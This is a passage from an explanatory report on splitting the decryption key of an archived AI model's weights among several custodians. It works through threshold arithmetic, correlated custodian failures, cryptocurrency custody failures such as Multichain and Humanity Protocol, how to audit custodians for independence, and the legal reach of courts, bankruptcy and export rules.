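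Lowering the threshold from 4-of-7 to 3-of-7 makes sense only if a loss would be more than about six times as harmful as a release. Between these extremes, 4-of-7 is the best of the seven-custodian rules, so it is a sensible default for an ordinary retired chatbot. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is different, because its release might well be thousands of times worse than its loss. One institution can also need different thresholds for different tasks. The managers of the internet's root key use 3-of-7 for one task and 5-of-7 for another.

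These ratios depend on the assumed values of p and q, so a developer should redo the calculation with its own estimates. If small changes to those estimates keep changing the preferred rule, the choice between the leading rules probably matters less than finding reliable custodians.

### What thirty years do to the odds

A low yearly chance of loss makes an archive look safer than it is, because losses accumulate. A share with a 2% yearly chance of loss has about a 55% chance of surviving 30 years. If nobody replaces lost shares, a 5-of-7 scheme has on average fewer than five shares left after 17 years, and by year 30 there is about a 69% chance that the model is unrecoverable.

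If the custodians notice and replace every lost share within the year, the 30-year figure falls to about 0.8%. (Methods for this come later, under keeping the shares usable.) The next table gives the chance of losing the model within 30 years, still assuming that each custodian has a 2% chance of losing its share each year.

| Rule | No replacement | Replacement every five years | Replacement every year |
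|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 2-of-3 | 43% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 3-of-5 | 42% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 4-of-7 | 40% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7 | 69% | 13% | 0.8% |

Replacing lost shares doesn't help a 3-of-3 scheme, because the first loss leaves too few shares to rebuild anything. For the other schemes, replacement matters more than the choice of threshold. A 5-of-7 scheme is several times safer than a 2-of-3 scheme if the custodians replace lost shares every year, but less safe if they never do. A developer that doubts the custodians will replace lost shares should choose a lower threshold or keep spare copies of each share.

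Stolen shares also accumulate, so a thief who copies one every few years can eventually have enough to reconstruct the weights. If each share has a 1% chance of being compromised each year and the custodians never reshare, the chance that at least five of seven shares are compromised within 30 years is about 1.5%. If the custodians issue a new set of shares every year and destroy the old one, stolen copies become useless and the chance drops to about six in 100 million. The second figure applies only to theft. Resharing doesn't protect against a dishonest custodian who stays in the scheme, because that person receives a new share along with everyone else.

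### When custodians share a weakness

Both formulas assume that custodians fail independently, and real institutions often don't. Suppose three of the seven keep the only copies of their shares with the same cloud provider, and that the provider has a 0.5% chance each year of permanently losing its customers' data. That loss would leave four shares, one fewer than a 5-of-7 scheme needs to recover the weights.

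This single event is about 19 times as likely as all the combinations of independent losses (0.026%), and it raises the total yearly chance of loss to about 0.53%. Over 30 years the chance is about 15%, compared with 0.8% for independent custodians. Replacing lost shares every year does not prevent this loss, because the accident leaves too few shares to make new ones.

The developer could move one of the three to another provider. The accident would then destroy only two shares, and the model would survive unless another custodian also lost a share that year. This lowers the total yearly chance of loss to about 0.07%. The developer could instead lower the threshold to four, which reduces the chance of loss to about 0.04% but makes release easier. Adding an eighth custodian at the same provider would not protect against the accident, because only four shares would still be left.

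Shared weaknesses distort the chance of release even more, because that chance is so small when custodians are independent. If all seven use the same program to handle their shares, someone could tamper with it so that it secretly copies every share. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of that would be nearly 500 times the risk calculated for independent custodians. Benaloh and colleagues note that election trustees typically run identical software, often on machines that a single authority gives them. In one Idaho county in 2022, the election administrator kept the trustees' devices and backup keys in its own safes, so one office held everything the threshold was supposed to keep apart.

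"Two in a billion" therefore means only that a release is unlikely to come from five independent corruptions. A designer gains little by lowering the figure further and should instead look for single events that could affect several custodians at once.

### Rules that treat custodians differently

A plain threshold counts every custodian equally. Shamir's 1979 paper describes how to weight custodians differently by giving some of them more than one share. In his example, any three shares are enough to sign a company's cheques. The president holds three and can sign alone, each vice-president holds two, and each executive holds one.

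A developer could use such weights to give a national library a veto. Suppose the threshold is five shares, the library holds three, and each of four universities holds one. The library and any two universities can open the model, but the universities alone have only four shares. If the library loses its shares, the model is lost, so the yearly chance of loss is at least the library's 2%. That is the same chance as with a single holder, and about 76 times the chance with seven custodians holding one share each. Under direct sharing, the library would also have to store three 2 TB files instead of one.

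Two-level rules divide the custodians into groups and set a threshold within each group as well as across the groups. Benaloh and colleagues mention a simple version from elections, in which trustees work in pairs and both members of a pair keep the same key. With three pairs, decryption needs one person from each. Under the same assumptions as before, the yearly chance of loss is 0.12% and the chance of release is about eight in a million. A plain 4-of-6 rule with the same six people lowers these chances to 0.015% and about one in seven million, so pairing adds nothing useful if the custodians are equally reliable and fail independently.

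Grouping custodians is useful when some of them are likely to fail together. For example, a government might seize or block the shares held in its country. A developer could recruit three custodians in each of three countries and require two custodians from each of at least two countries. The dealer can enforce this rule by applying Shamir's scheme twice, first to split the secret among the countries and then to split each country's share among its custodians.

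In this example, the secret is again 42 and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The dealer first splits the secret 2-of-3 with the line 42 + 17x, which produces the numbers 59, 76 and 93 for the three countries. Instead of handing these out, the dealer splits each one again. The line 59 + 20x gives the first country's custodians 79, 2 and 22, and the line 76 + 30x gives the second country's custodians 9, 39 and 69. The dealer splits the third country's number in the same way, using another line.

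To recover the secret, the first two custodians in the first country calculate 2·79 − 2 = 156 and subtract 97 to get 59. The first two in the second country calculate 2·9 − 39 = −21 and add 97 to get 76. The two countries then combine these results to get the secret, 2·59 − 76 = 42. If all three custodians in the first country collude, they learn 59 but nothing about the secret.

A plain 5-of-9 rule does better than the country rule when failures are independent. Its yearly chance of loss is about 0.4 in a million, compared with 4 in a million, and release is about 20 times less likely. But if one country's custodians all drop out, the chance of losing the model during the rest of that year is about 0.57% under 5-of-9 and 0.24% under the country rule. Counting both kinds of failure, the country rule protects better against loss if a whole country drops out more often than about once in 900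 years.

The country rule also works when the custodians are spread unevenly across countries. If five of nine were in the United States, they could open the model without anyone abroad under a 5-of-9 rule, but not under a rule requiring custodians from two countries.

The extra protection makes the scheme harder to run. The dealer has to make four splits and check each one. A custodian who leaves needs a successor in the same country, or over time the groups will no longer match the countries. The threshold also can't be stated as a single number. Four custodians are enough if two come from each of two countries, but five are too few if three come from one country and one from each of the others. Whoever organises an opening in 2055 will need written instructions that explain this, and should be able to test them on a dummy secret.

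Requiring fewer than all n custodians can also make the mathematics harder to check if the custodians generate the key together, without a dealer. In the all-of-n method that Helios uses, each trustee's part fits into about a dozen lines of Python, which an expert can review during the meeting. A threshold version needs several rounds of secret messages between the trustees, and Benaloh and colleagues expect that even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing its code on the spot.

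One published protocol of this kind, from 2013, contains a serious mistake, even though it came with a proof that it was secure for any threshold. In one example, two of three trustees are dishonest. One of them waits for the others' public values, then chooses its own so that the combined public key matches a private key it already knows. The honest trustee's checks all succeed, but the dishonest trustee who chose last can now decrypt everything alone. The voting system Belenios, which cited this protocol, avoided the problem because its version requires an additional proof from each trustee.

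The original design behind these protocols assumes that most participants are honest. A 5-of-7 scheme is meant to stay secure even if four custodians, a majority, are dishonest, so it needs a protocol with stronger protection. A developer archiving its own model can avoid the problem by acting as the dealer, because it has already had the readable weights and learns nothing new from seeing the key.

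## Choosing custodians who do not fail together

Cryptocurrency firms have years of experience splitting control of something valuable, because whoever has the private key to a coin can spend it and nobody can reverse the payment. They mostly use one of two methods.

In a multi-signature wallet, each keyholder has their own complete key. The blockchain, the public ledger that records who owns which coins, accepts a payment only if enough keyholders have signed it. In multi-party computation, there is a single key, and the holders of its shares sign with it without assembling the key.

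Shamir's scheme lets custodians calculate with a secret that none of them has. Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 64, 96 and 41 of the secret 42, modulo 97. To find ten times the secret, each multiplies its own share by 10, which gives 58, 87 and 22 modulo 97. Combining these with the usual multipliers gives 3·58 − 3·87 + 22 = −65, and adding 97 gives 32. This is the correct answer, because 420 leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 97, and nobody had to reconstruct 42 to get it. Anyone could divide this result by 10 to find the secret, so real systems use calculations that nobody knows how to reverse.

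The payments company Ripple sells a version with four nodes, the computers that hold the shares. According to Ripple's *Multi-party computation (MPC) overview*, any three nodes can sign, and Ripple runs two and the customer runs two. Neither side can spend the money alone, but either can block every payment by switching off its nodes. NEAR One's *NEAR MPC* describes the signing network of the NEAR blockchain, where the operators also generate the shares together, so no dealer ever knew the whole key.

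Multi-party computation adds little to an archive of model weights. The custodians could decrypt the weights without assembling the key, but the readable weights would still end up on some machine, where a thief could copy them without needing the key. The firms' experience of choosing keyholders, much of it bad, is more useful.

### Three countries, two companies

The US custodian BitGo holds the bitcoin behind WBTC, a token that people trade on other blockchains in place of bitcoin. In 2024 the reserve was 154,266 bitcoins, worth $9.2 billion, according to Blockworks' *BitGo moves to allay fears over WBTC custodial changes*. Moving the bitcoin required two of three keys, and BitGo held all three in the United States. It planned to give one to BiT Global, a Hong Kong company. Critics objected to a suggestion that BiT Global would also hold a backup key, because the Hong Kong authorities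 could then have obtained the two keys needed from one firm. BitGo replied that its Singapore company would keep the third key.

Under the revised plan, no country had more than one key, but two BitGo companies together still had enough keys to move everything. BitGo also announced that it would own a minority stake in the joint venture with BiT Global and supply the same storage technology, so even the Hong Kong key was only partly independent of BitGo.

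The US company Onramp spreads keys across three unrelated companies and again requires two. In Onramp's *Multi-Institution Custody*, business accounts use Onramp, Tetra Trust in Canada and CoinCover in Britain. For individuals, BitGo replaces Tetra by default, so American companies hold two of the three keys. Onramp advertises that no single government action can reach its clients' bitcoin. This claim is more plausible for the business accounts.

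BitGo is also a keyholder for AnchorWatch, another provider on Onramp's list. Investment funds also rely on the same few suppliers. Osprey Bitcoin Trust's *Prospectus* (2025) and Franklin Templeton's *Annual report pursuant to Section 13 or 15(d)* describe funds with different sponsors, but both funds keep their bitcoin with Coinbase Custody and have CSC Delaware Trust Company as trustee. A developer could give shares to two seemingly unrelated institutions and later find that both had passed them to the same vault.

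### Multichain

Multichain ran a bridge between blockchains. A user locked tokens on one chain and received matching tokens on another, which kept their value only while the locked ones stayed where they were. Multichain had split the key to the locked tokens among 21 nodes, any 11 of which could sign, and at least seven security firms had audited the code. Before Multichain collapsed, Lavi_54 and dabar_90 noted in *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment* that many of the node operators belonged to Multichain's own team, although Multichain described them as various organisations and individuals. They also reported that the network had moved users' locked tokens elsewhere without permission, which led critics to conclude that the nodes were closely coordinated.

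On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home. White recounts in *Issue 28* that users began to complain of stuck transfers that day. The project first blamed a slow server upgrade, then "force majeure".

In a July statement that appears in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the team said it had contacted the node operators after the arrest and learned that they could no longer get into their servers. All the nodes had been running in Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in. The police also had his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases.

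On 4 June Zhaojun's family got into the cloud account with information from his home computer, and they let engineers use that computer to repair parts of the bridge. On 7 July someone emptied wallets that the nodes were supposed to protect. Zhaojun's sister found that someone had logged in to the cloud account from an IP address in Kunming and transferred the money. Two days later she moved the remaining funds to her own wallets, which the team described as an attempt to save them. Police detained her on 13 July, and Multichain closed the next day. The team could not take down the website because it had no access to the domain account.

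The Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024) puts the first transfer at over $127 million. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* puts the second at about $107 million, while DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested* puts it at $220 million. Nobody has shown who made the first transfer, though Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis suspected an inside job. The US Justice Department could not identify the thieves, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025), and in October 2025 liquidators were still trying to recover $63 million in frozen tokens.

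Fantom Foundation, which had tokens in the bridge, argued in the Singapore case that Multichain's terms promised nodes "incapable of one-person control". Multichain did not defend itself, so the court awarded about $2.2 million without deciding whether the company had broken that promise.

One cloud login was enough to lock everybody out of the bridge or to take the money, even though the design was supposed to require a thief to corrupt 11 operators and to survive losing ten. The security researcher Mikko Ohtamaa told DL News that anyone could easily have discovered the dependence on a single account, but the auditors had looked only at the code. He thought they should also ask which legal entities control the keys. Auditors seem to have kept checking only code. Runtime Verification (2026) describes a $292 million theft from the crypto project Kelp DAO, which had passed an audit even though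 a single signer protected the money.

An archive can avoid Multichain's mistake fairly easily, since a key share that custodians need once in twenty years can sit in a safe instead of on a server. But Multichain's customers noticed the trouble at once because they used the bridge every day. If an archive's custodians lost access to their shares, the loss might go unnoticed until they next tried to open the archive.

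### Humanity Protocol

Humanity Protocol, a company that verifies people's identities by scanning their palms, lost control of its own cryptocurrency on 8 June 2026. Its multi-signature wallets required three of six keys on the Ethereum blockchain and three of five on BNB Smart Chain. Only four people controlled the eleven keys, as the chief executive confirmed in remarks collected by Rekt's *Humanity Protocol* (2026).

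In its incident report, the company traced the hack to a single computer. According to The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine*, someone had accidentally backed up seven keys to it, including three from each wallet, around June 2025, while the company was launching its network.

The security firm Quantstamp examined the director's devices for the company and published its findings three days after the theft. Its *Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that the director opened an attachment to an email that seemed to come from a Korean cryptocurrency exchange. The attachment installed malware that gave the attacker remote control of his Windows machine, and neither of the machine's two antivirus programs detected it. The attacker copied the keys, used three of them to take over the token's contract on BNB Smart Chain, and created about 100 million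 new tokens there.

The two accounts differ on Ethereum, where Quantstamp attributes the theft of another 141 million tokens to a single account key. In both accounts, three of the five BNB keys were on one machine, which was enough to meet the threshold. Some analysts suspected that insiders had staged the theft, but nobody has established this. MetaMask is a wallet that runs in a web browser. In a message on the blockchain, the attacker claimed to have been preparing to deceive four developers in three time zones before finding "just one guy with six signer keys in his metamask".

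The chief executive explained that the company had created some of the keys in one place and then handed them out. A system fails even the lowest level of the CryptoCurrency Certification Consortium's security standard if one person has to generate key material and pass it to another. A developer that acts as dealer for its own archive does the same thing. This is harmless while the developer still has the readable weights, but a forgotten copy of the shares becomes dangerous once the developer deletes the weights. Resharing would not help, because five old shares would still recover the same key. The key ceremony must therefore ensure that the dealer's machine keeps nothing.

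### An audit for independence

Outsiders cannot tell from a wallet's settings whether its keys are all on one laptop. QuillAudits' *Humanity Protocol* acknowledges that the firm's checking tool cannot detect this either. An assessor has to ask what each custodian depends on and then compare the answers.

The assessor records each custodian's answers under the eight headings below and counts how many custodians share each answer. Under a k-of-n rule, anything that k custodians have in common could cause a release, and anything that n − k + 1 have in common could cause a loss.

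| Dependency | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Owner | Share registers, and a chart of the corporate group up to the people who control it |
| Funder | Accounts, grant agreements, and proof of money set aside for keeping the share |
| Cloud provider | The name on the account, its bills and its recovery contacts; a login while everyone outside the custodian is locked out |
| Hardware supplier | Purchase records, with the model and firmware version of every device that handles the share |
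| Software | The exact version of every program; recovery of a dummy secret with a second program by different programmers |
| Staff | Names, employers and outside posts of everyone who can reach the share; entry logs for the safe |
| Government | Place of incorporation, the parent company's home, the share's actual location, and the keyholders' nationality and residence |
| Insurer | The whole policy, including its limits, exclusions and grounds for cancellation |

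Separate names or addresses are weak evidence of separate operators. Threshold Network's *Mainnet Trust Disclosure (Provider Answers)* answers a question about the number of node operators with a count of 439 blockchain addresses, but one person can have many addresses. The blogger alinush lists eight of NEAR's key operators, two of which appear to belong to organisations affiliated with NEAR.

Operators with different owners can still have the same source of income. *Establish a Sustainable MPC Node Infrastructure Financing Program Funded via Protocol Emissions* (Ternullo and Cole, 2026) proposed paying NEAR's operators in newly issued tokens. If the token's price collapsed, all of them would lose that income at the same time.

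Several organisations can also depend on one cloud account. The IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group* describes how US authorities took over an account that hosted systems for several of the group's subsidiaries, which they accuse of money laundering. Hardware is harder to diversify because so few companies make it. NEAR One publishes how many of its operators run in a protected area of an Intel processor. This protection should make each operator harder to attack, but one flaw in Intel's design could expose many of them.

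Shared software has a poor record. Verichains' *[VSA-2022-120] Multichain* reports a flaw that let an attacker extract a Multichain key after taking part in a single signing, and every node was running the vulnerable program. Trail of Bits (2026) reviewed NEAR One's signing software and found two serious flaws that could also have exposed the secret key.

Insurance is probably the least important of the eight. Onramp holds over $1 billion in bitcoin but is insured for up to $50 million, and no payment would bring back a lost model. A shared insurer matters mainly because it could cancel several custodians' policies in the same month, and they might then give up their shares.

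Standard audit reports assess each custodian separately, so they can miss risks that custodians share. CIRO, which regulates Canadian investment dealers, expects every custodian of digital assets to have a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor tests whether security controls worked over a period of months. Seven custodians could each have an excellent report and all rent space in the same building. One assessor therefore needs to compare all seven custodians' files.

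That assessor's notes would help a thief find the shares. KPMG's *The importance of custodians in bitcoin adoption and ownership* (2024) argues that key locations and the controls around them must stay secret. The assessor could publish only the counts, for example that no cloud company serves more than two custodians, and leave exact addresses out of the file.

The answers will also change as custodians merge, switch suppliers and hire each other's staff, so their contracts should require notice of any change under the eight headings. The contracts should also cover subcontractors. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Digital Asset Custody Code of Practice 2022* (2022) treats a firm with only partial control of clients' keys as a custodian, and it requires a firm that outsources custody to check that the other custodian meets comparable standards.

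### Which institutions to ask

No kind of institution is a good custodian in every respect. The ratings below are judgements about typical cases, and a particular university or company could easily be an exception.

| Custodian | Lifespan | Competence with keys | Motive to defect | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Often a century or more | Good experts, uneven security | Low to moderate; researchers may want the model | Donors, home government |
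| Foundation | As long as its endowment | Usually has to hire it | Low, unless its cause gives it a view on the model | Founder, main donor |
| Government AI institute | Unproven; the first date from 2023 | High | Moderate; the state may want the model | Ministers can simply instruct it |
| Commercial custodian | One or two decades so far | Highest | Low while its reputation is worth more than the model | Owners, regulators, buyers |
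| Rival developer | Uncertain | High | Highest | Investors, home government |
| International body | Many decades | Varies, often slow | Low | The states that fund it |

Commercial custodians are the obvious choice for keeping a secret safe over the next year, but universities are the obvious choice if it must stay safe until 2060. Regulation makes commercial custodians more dependable. For example, CIRO, Canada's investment industry regulator, requires them to hold at least $10 million of capital if they are Canadian and $100 million if they are foreign. But regulation also gives a government more influence over them. BitGo, for instance, applied in 2025 to the OCC, a US federal banking regulator, to turn its state trust company into a national trust bank (OCC, 2025).

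A rival developer is the riskiest candidate, since it has the computers to run a stolen model and a commercial reason to want one. But a single share would reveal nothing about the weights, and the rival knows how to protect weights because it has to protect its own. One rival on a panel of seven seems tolerable, but two would be harder to justify, especially if each also has its own archive and they could trade shares.

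Government institutes need similar limits. Even a scrupulous institute may have to obey a minister, so it is safer to count it together with every other custodian that the same government can compel.

### A panel of seven

Suppose a developer has encrypted a retired model and given each of seven custodians a full copy of the ciphertext and one share of the key. Any five together can open the archive. The custodians have seven different owners in four countries, so the group looks varied.

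| Custodian | Country | Who pays for custody | Only copy of the share | Program that handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University A | United States | Developer | Cloud company X | P |
| University B | Britain | Developer | Safe | P |
| Foundation | Netherlands | Developer | Cloud company X | P |
| Government AI institute | Britain | British government | Safe | Q |
| Commercial custodian | United States | Developer | Own data centre | P |
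| Rival developer | United States | Itself | Cloud company X | P |
| International body | Switzerland | Member states | Safe | Q |

Three custodians keep the only copies of their shares with cloud company X, so one accident there could make the model unrecoverable, as in the previous section's example. An American order to withhold shares would also affect three custodians, and nobody could reconstruct the model while the order stood.

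The developer's own bankruptcy could be worse, because it would end payments to four custodians. If they stopped looking after their shares, only three would remain. This is the panel's most embarrassing weakness, since the developer set up the archive largely so that it would outlast the developer.

None of these events would release the weights. A tampered version of program P could release them, because five custodians use it and a thief could steal the ciphertext from any custodian. A British order would affect only two custodians, so the other five, exactly the number required, could still open the model.

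Most of these problems are cheap to fix. The developer can pay the four custodians a lump sum at the start, as long as its creditors cannot later reclaim the money. The custodians that use company X can move their shares to safes. Replacing University A with a Japanese university would leave two custodians in the United States. The American and British governments together could then reach four shares, which is enough to block an opening but one short of the five needed to carry it out.

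Under a 5-of-7 rule, no single problem should affect more than two custodians, so the panel needs at least four different answers under every heading. A 4-of-7 rule survives the loss or theft of three shares, so three different answers are enough. This makes a 4-of-7 panel considerably easier to staff, which is another reason to prefer that rule for an ordinary retired model.

Four separately written programs would be a lot to ask for, but custodians can mostly avoid needing them by running no software on their shares until an opening, and then using a computer that has never been online. The dealer's program is still a shared weakness because it creates all seven shares. A trial recovery with a second program would reveal wrong shares, but not whether an attacker could predict the dealer's random numbers.

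## What courts, insolvency officials and export rules can reach

Splitting a key means an authority has to deal with more people, but each of them still has to obey the law. In the revised 5-of-7 panel, two custodians are in the United States, two in Britain, and one each in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Japan. An authority needs five of their shares to read the model, but disabling three is enough to lock or destroy it. Until the developer deletes its own readable copy, an authority can go to the developer instead.

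### Seizing or demanding a share

When police seize the only copy of a share, the government obtains it and the custodians can no longer use it. Britain could seize both shares on its territory, but it would need three more to reconstruct the model. Keeping a spare copy of each share elsewhere lets the custodians replace a seized share but doesn't stop the government from reading the copy it seized.

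An authority can also order a custodian to hand over its share. Part III of Britain's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* lets police, intelligence agencies and other authorities with the right permission serve a notice on anyone they reasonably believe has a key to encrypted data. The authority must have obtained the data lawfully or be likely to, which is an easy condition to meet here because both British custodians have the full ciphertext.

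A custodian might argue that a single share unlocks nothing and so isn't a key. As the Act stood in 2008, this argument would probably fail. It defines a key as any data that, "with or without other keys", gives access to the encrypted data or helps to make it intelligible. Anyone who cannot decrypt the data alone must hand over whatever key they have. (Parliament has amended the Act since, so a British custodian should check the current wording.)

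A custodian with one share is in one respect worse off than someone with the whole key. The holder of the whole key can normally comply by supplying the decrypted files, and the authorities can insist on the key itself only in special circumstances. The custodian has to give up its share because it cannot produce readable weights.

Proportionality is a better argument. The notice must be necessary for a purpose such as national security or preventing crime, and proportionate to what the authorities hope to achieve. If they are unlikely to get the other shares, the custodian can argue that handing over its own share would achieve nothing. This defence weakens as other governments cooperate, because investigators who already have four shares have a strong reason to demand a fifth.

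Knowingly failing to comply with the notice can bring up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. The notice can also require secrecy, and breaching that requirement can bring up to five years, so a custodian might be unable to warn the other six that the government has its share. The Act provides a defence if the warning came automatically from software designed to signal that a key is no longer secure, and the person could not reasonably have stopped it. This defence is little help to a custodian who keeps its share on a metal plate in a safe. Resharing on a fixed schedule is more useful, because it makes a surrendered share obsolete without anyone disclosing the notice.

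Custodians should keep a dated, witnessed record each time they destroy an old share. If prosecutors show that someone once had a key, the Act presumes that they still have it unless they produce enough evidence to put the matter in doubt.

American authorities rely on more general powers, such as subpoenas and search warrants. The All Writs Act of 1789 also lets federal courts order third parties to give reasonable help. In 2016 a magistrate judge used it to order Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that it would have to write new software to defeat its own security, and the FBI found another way in before higher courts could settle the question. A custodian would have a weaker objection, because it would only have to copy out 32 bytes. It also could not rely on the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, which does not cover organisations.

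Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud provider that receives a valid warrant must produce customer data it controls, wherever the data is stored. If the Dutch foundation stores its share with an American cloud company, an American court may be able to get the share without involving the Netherlands.

To obtain a share held in a Japanese safe, American prosecutors would normally ask Japan for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Japanese officials would apply their own law and could refuse on grounds the treaty allows. The process often takes months. Even with Britain's help, America would be one share short and would need a third government. If three governments agree after separate legal proceedings, the panel has probably given as much protection as it should.

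The international body may be an exception, because treaties often give such organisations immunity from lawsuits and searches and make their archives inviolable. If so, neither Swiss police nor a foreign court could normally compel it to hand over its share. The immunity would also make it hard to sue the body for breaking the custody contract, so the developer should ask for a written waiver covering contract disputes.

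### When the developer or a custodian goes bankrupt

When an AI developer goes bankrupt in the United States, its property passes into an estate that a trustee, or the developer's own managers under court supervision, must use for the benefit of creditors. The weights may be the estate's most valuable asset. Copyright probably doesn't protect them, since no person wrote the numbers, but a developer that has kept them confidential can claim them as a trade secret, and giving custodians encrypted copies should not change that. The trustee can sell the weights even if they are sensitive. In 2025, for example, a bankruptcy court approved the genetic-testing company 23andMe's $305 million sale, which included customers' genetic data, over the objections of several states.

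If a bankrupt developer has deleted its readable copy of the weights, the trustee will want the shares. A contractual right to recall them would pass to the estate, and the trustee could use it or sell it along with the weights. Even without such a right, the Bankruptcy Code lets a court order people to hand over recorded information relating to the developer's property, and a share of the key to its weights seems to qualify.

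Such an order would reach the two American custodians directly. For the others, the trustee would need help from foreign courts. Britain and Japan, like the United States, have adopted versions of a United Nations model law on cross-border insolvency, which lets courts help foreign insolvency officials gather information about a debtor's assets. Custodians in those three countries hold exactly five of the seven shares. The panel was designed with police and ministers in mind, and it looked safe against any two governments. It may be less safe against a bankruptcy trustee, because courts are generally more willing to help a foreign trustee than a foreign spy agency.

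The developer can reduce this risk by giving up ownership early. An independent foundation could receive the encrypted copies, the key shares and a permanent licence to preserve the model, while the developer kept its own commercial rights. If the developer later went bankrupt, the trustee could sell only what it had kept. Clauses that take property away from a company when it goes bankrupt are generally unenforceable under American bankruptcy law, so a contract that promised the archive to the foundation "upon insolvency" would probably fail. Creditors can also challenge gifts and underpriced transfers that an insolvent company made in the two years before bankruptcy, and often earlier ones under state law. They could challenge the lump sum that pays the custodians on the same grounds, so the developer should pay it while it is clearly solvent and keep evidence that the price was fair.

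A trustee can also reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. The US Supreme Court held in Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology (2019) that rejection is a breach and does not take back rights the company has already granted. A custodian could then claim damages, and rejection alone would not oblige it to return its share. But it might no longer have to look after the share, which is another reason to pay custodians in advance.

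If a custodian goes bankrupt, the closest precedents come from cryptocurrency. In January 2023 Judge Martin Glenn ruled that Celsius, a bankrupt lender, owned about $4.2 billion of coins in its interest-paying accounts because its terms of use had transferred ownership from the customers. Celsius also offered custody accounts whose terms left ownership with the customer, and Glenn had already approved the return of some of those coins. A custody contract should therefore state that the custodian owns neither the share nor the ciphertext and holds them only for safekeeping.

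In 2023 UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that works on private law, adopted principles on digital assets that would likewise keep assets a custodian maintains for a client out of reach of the custodian's own creditors. But the principles are only guidance for legislators, and they cover electronic records that one person can control exclusively, such as a bitcoin. Seven people have copies of the ciphertext, so none of them controls it exclusively, and a single share gives its holder no control over anything. A court might still apply the same reasoning, but the developer can't rely on that.

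When a custodian goes bankrupt, neglect is a bigger danger to its share than creditors, who have little reason to want something that would fetch nothing at auction. A trustee who is closing the office may throw out the contents of its safe. The other custodians can't just collect the share, because an American bankruptcy automatically bars outsiders from taking property in the company's possession, even if it belongs to someone else. The six of them can ask the court for permission or reshare the key without the bankrupt custodian.

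### Orders to delete a model

Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has sometimes required companies to delete algorithms as well as the data behind them. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, agreed to delete facial-recognition models developed with its users' pictures. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a broader order over its use of facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. The order required it to delete images and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. These models were much smaller than those a developer would archive, but an order like Rite Aid's would require the developer to contact every custodian.

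Under copyright law, an American court that finds infringement can also order the destruction of the infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. In its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporated its journalism. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 required it to destroy pirated book files but not its models.

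Courts disagree about whether weights are a copy of the works a model was trained on. In November 2025 the English High Court decided in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because they had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them. These were first-instance decisions about different models and claims. Even so, a German custodian and a British one might have to treat the same file differently.

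An American injunction binds the losing party, its employees and agents, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. A university in Japan that accepted a share years before the lawsuit can argue that it belongs to none of these groups. A court would need to reach three independent custodians to make the model unrecoverable without the developer's help, but the revised panel has only two in the United States.

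If the developer can recall the shares, placing custodians in different countries does not keep the shares out of a court's reach. The court can order the developer to recall them and fine it for contempt if it refuses. The seven custodians must then return their shares under their contracts, even in countries where the order has no force. Disclosure demands can also reach the shares through the developer. American litigation rules let a court demand documents that a party has a legal right to obtain, and the British Act treats a person as possessing a key if they have an immediate right to have someone supply it. Under that definition, a developer with a recall power possesses all seven shares, so one notice to the developer could be enough to open the archive.

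It is safer to leave recall decisions to the custodians than to give the developer a recall power. The developer may have good reasons to want one, since a custodian might become careless or an archived model might turn out to be more dangerous than the developer thought. In either case the developer can ask the custodians to act but cannot force them to. The custodians can exclude a careless member by resharing.

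Courts sometimes forbid deletion as well. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. A developer that wipes its last readable copy of a model during a lawsuit, or custodians who destroy old shares after resharing, could break a similar order without intending to hide anything. Both should check for pending litigation before they delete.

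### Sending ciphertext and shares abroad

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first American export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the control excluded models with openly available weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

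The AI Diffusion Rule would have complicated split custody. Controlled weights could not go to arms-embargoed countries such as China. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in a favoured group of countries could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes. A foundation's safe would probably not have qualified, and Switzerland was not in the favoured group.

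Companies never had to find out, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before they had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Commerce rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips. This also removed the export classification for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

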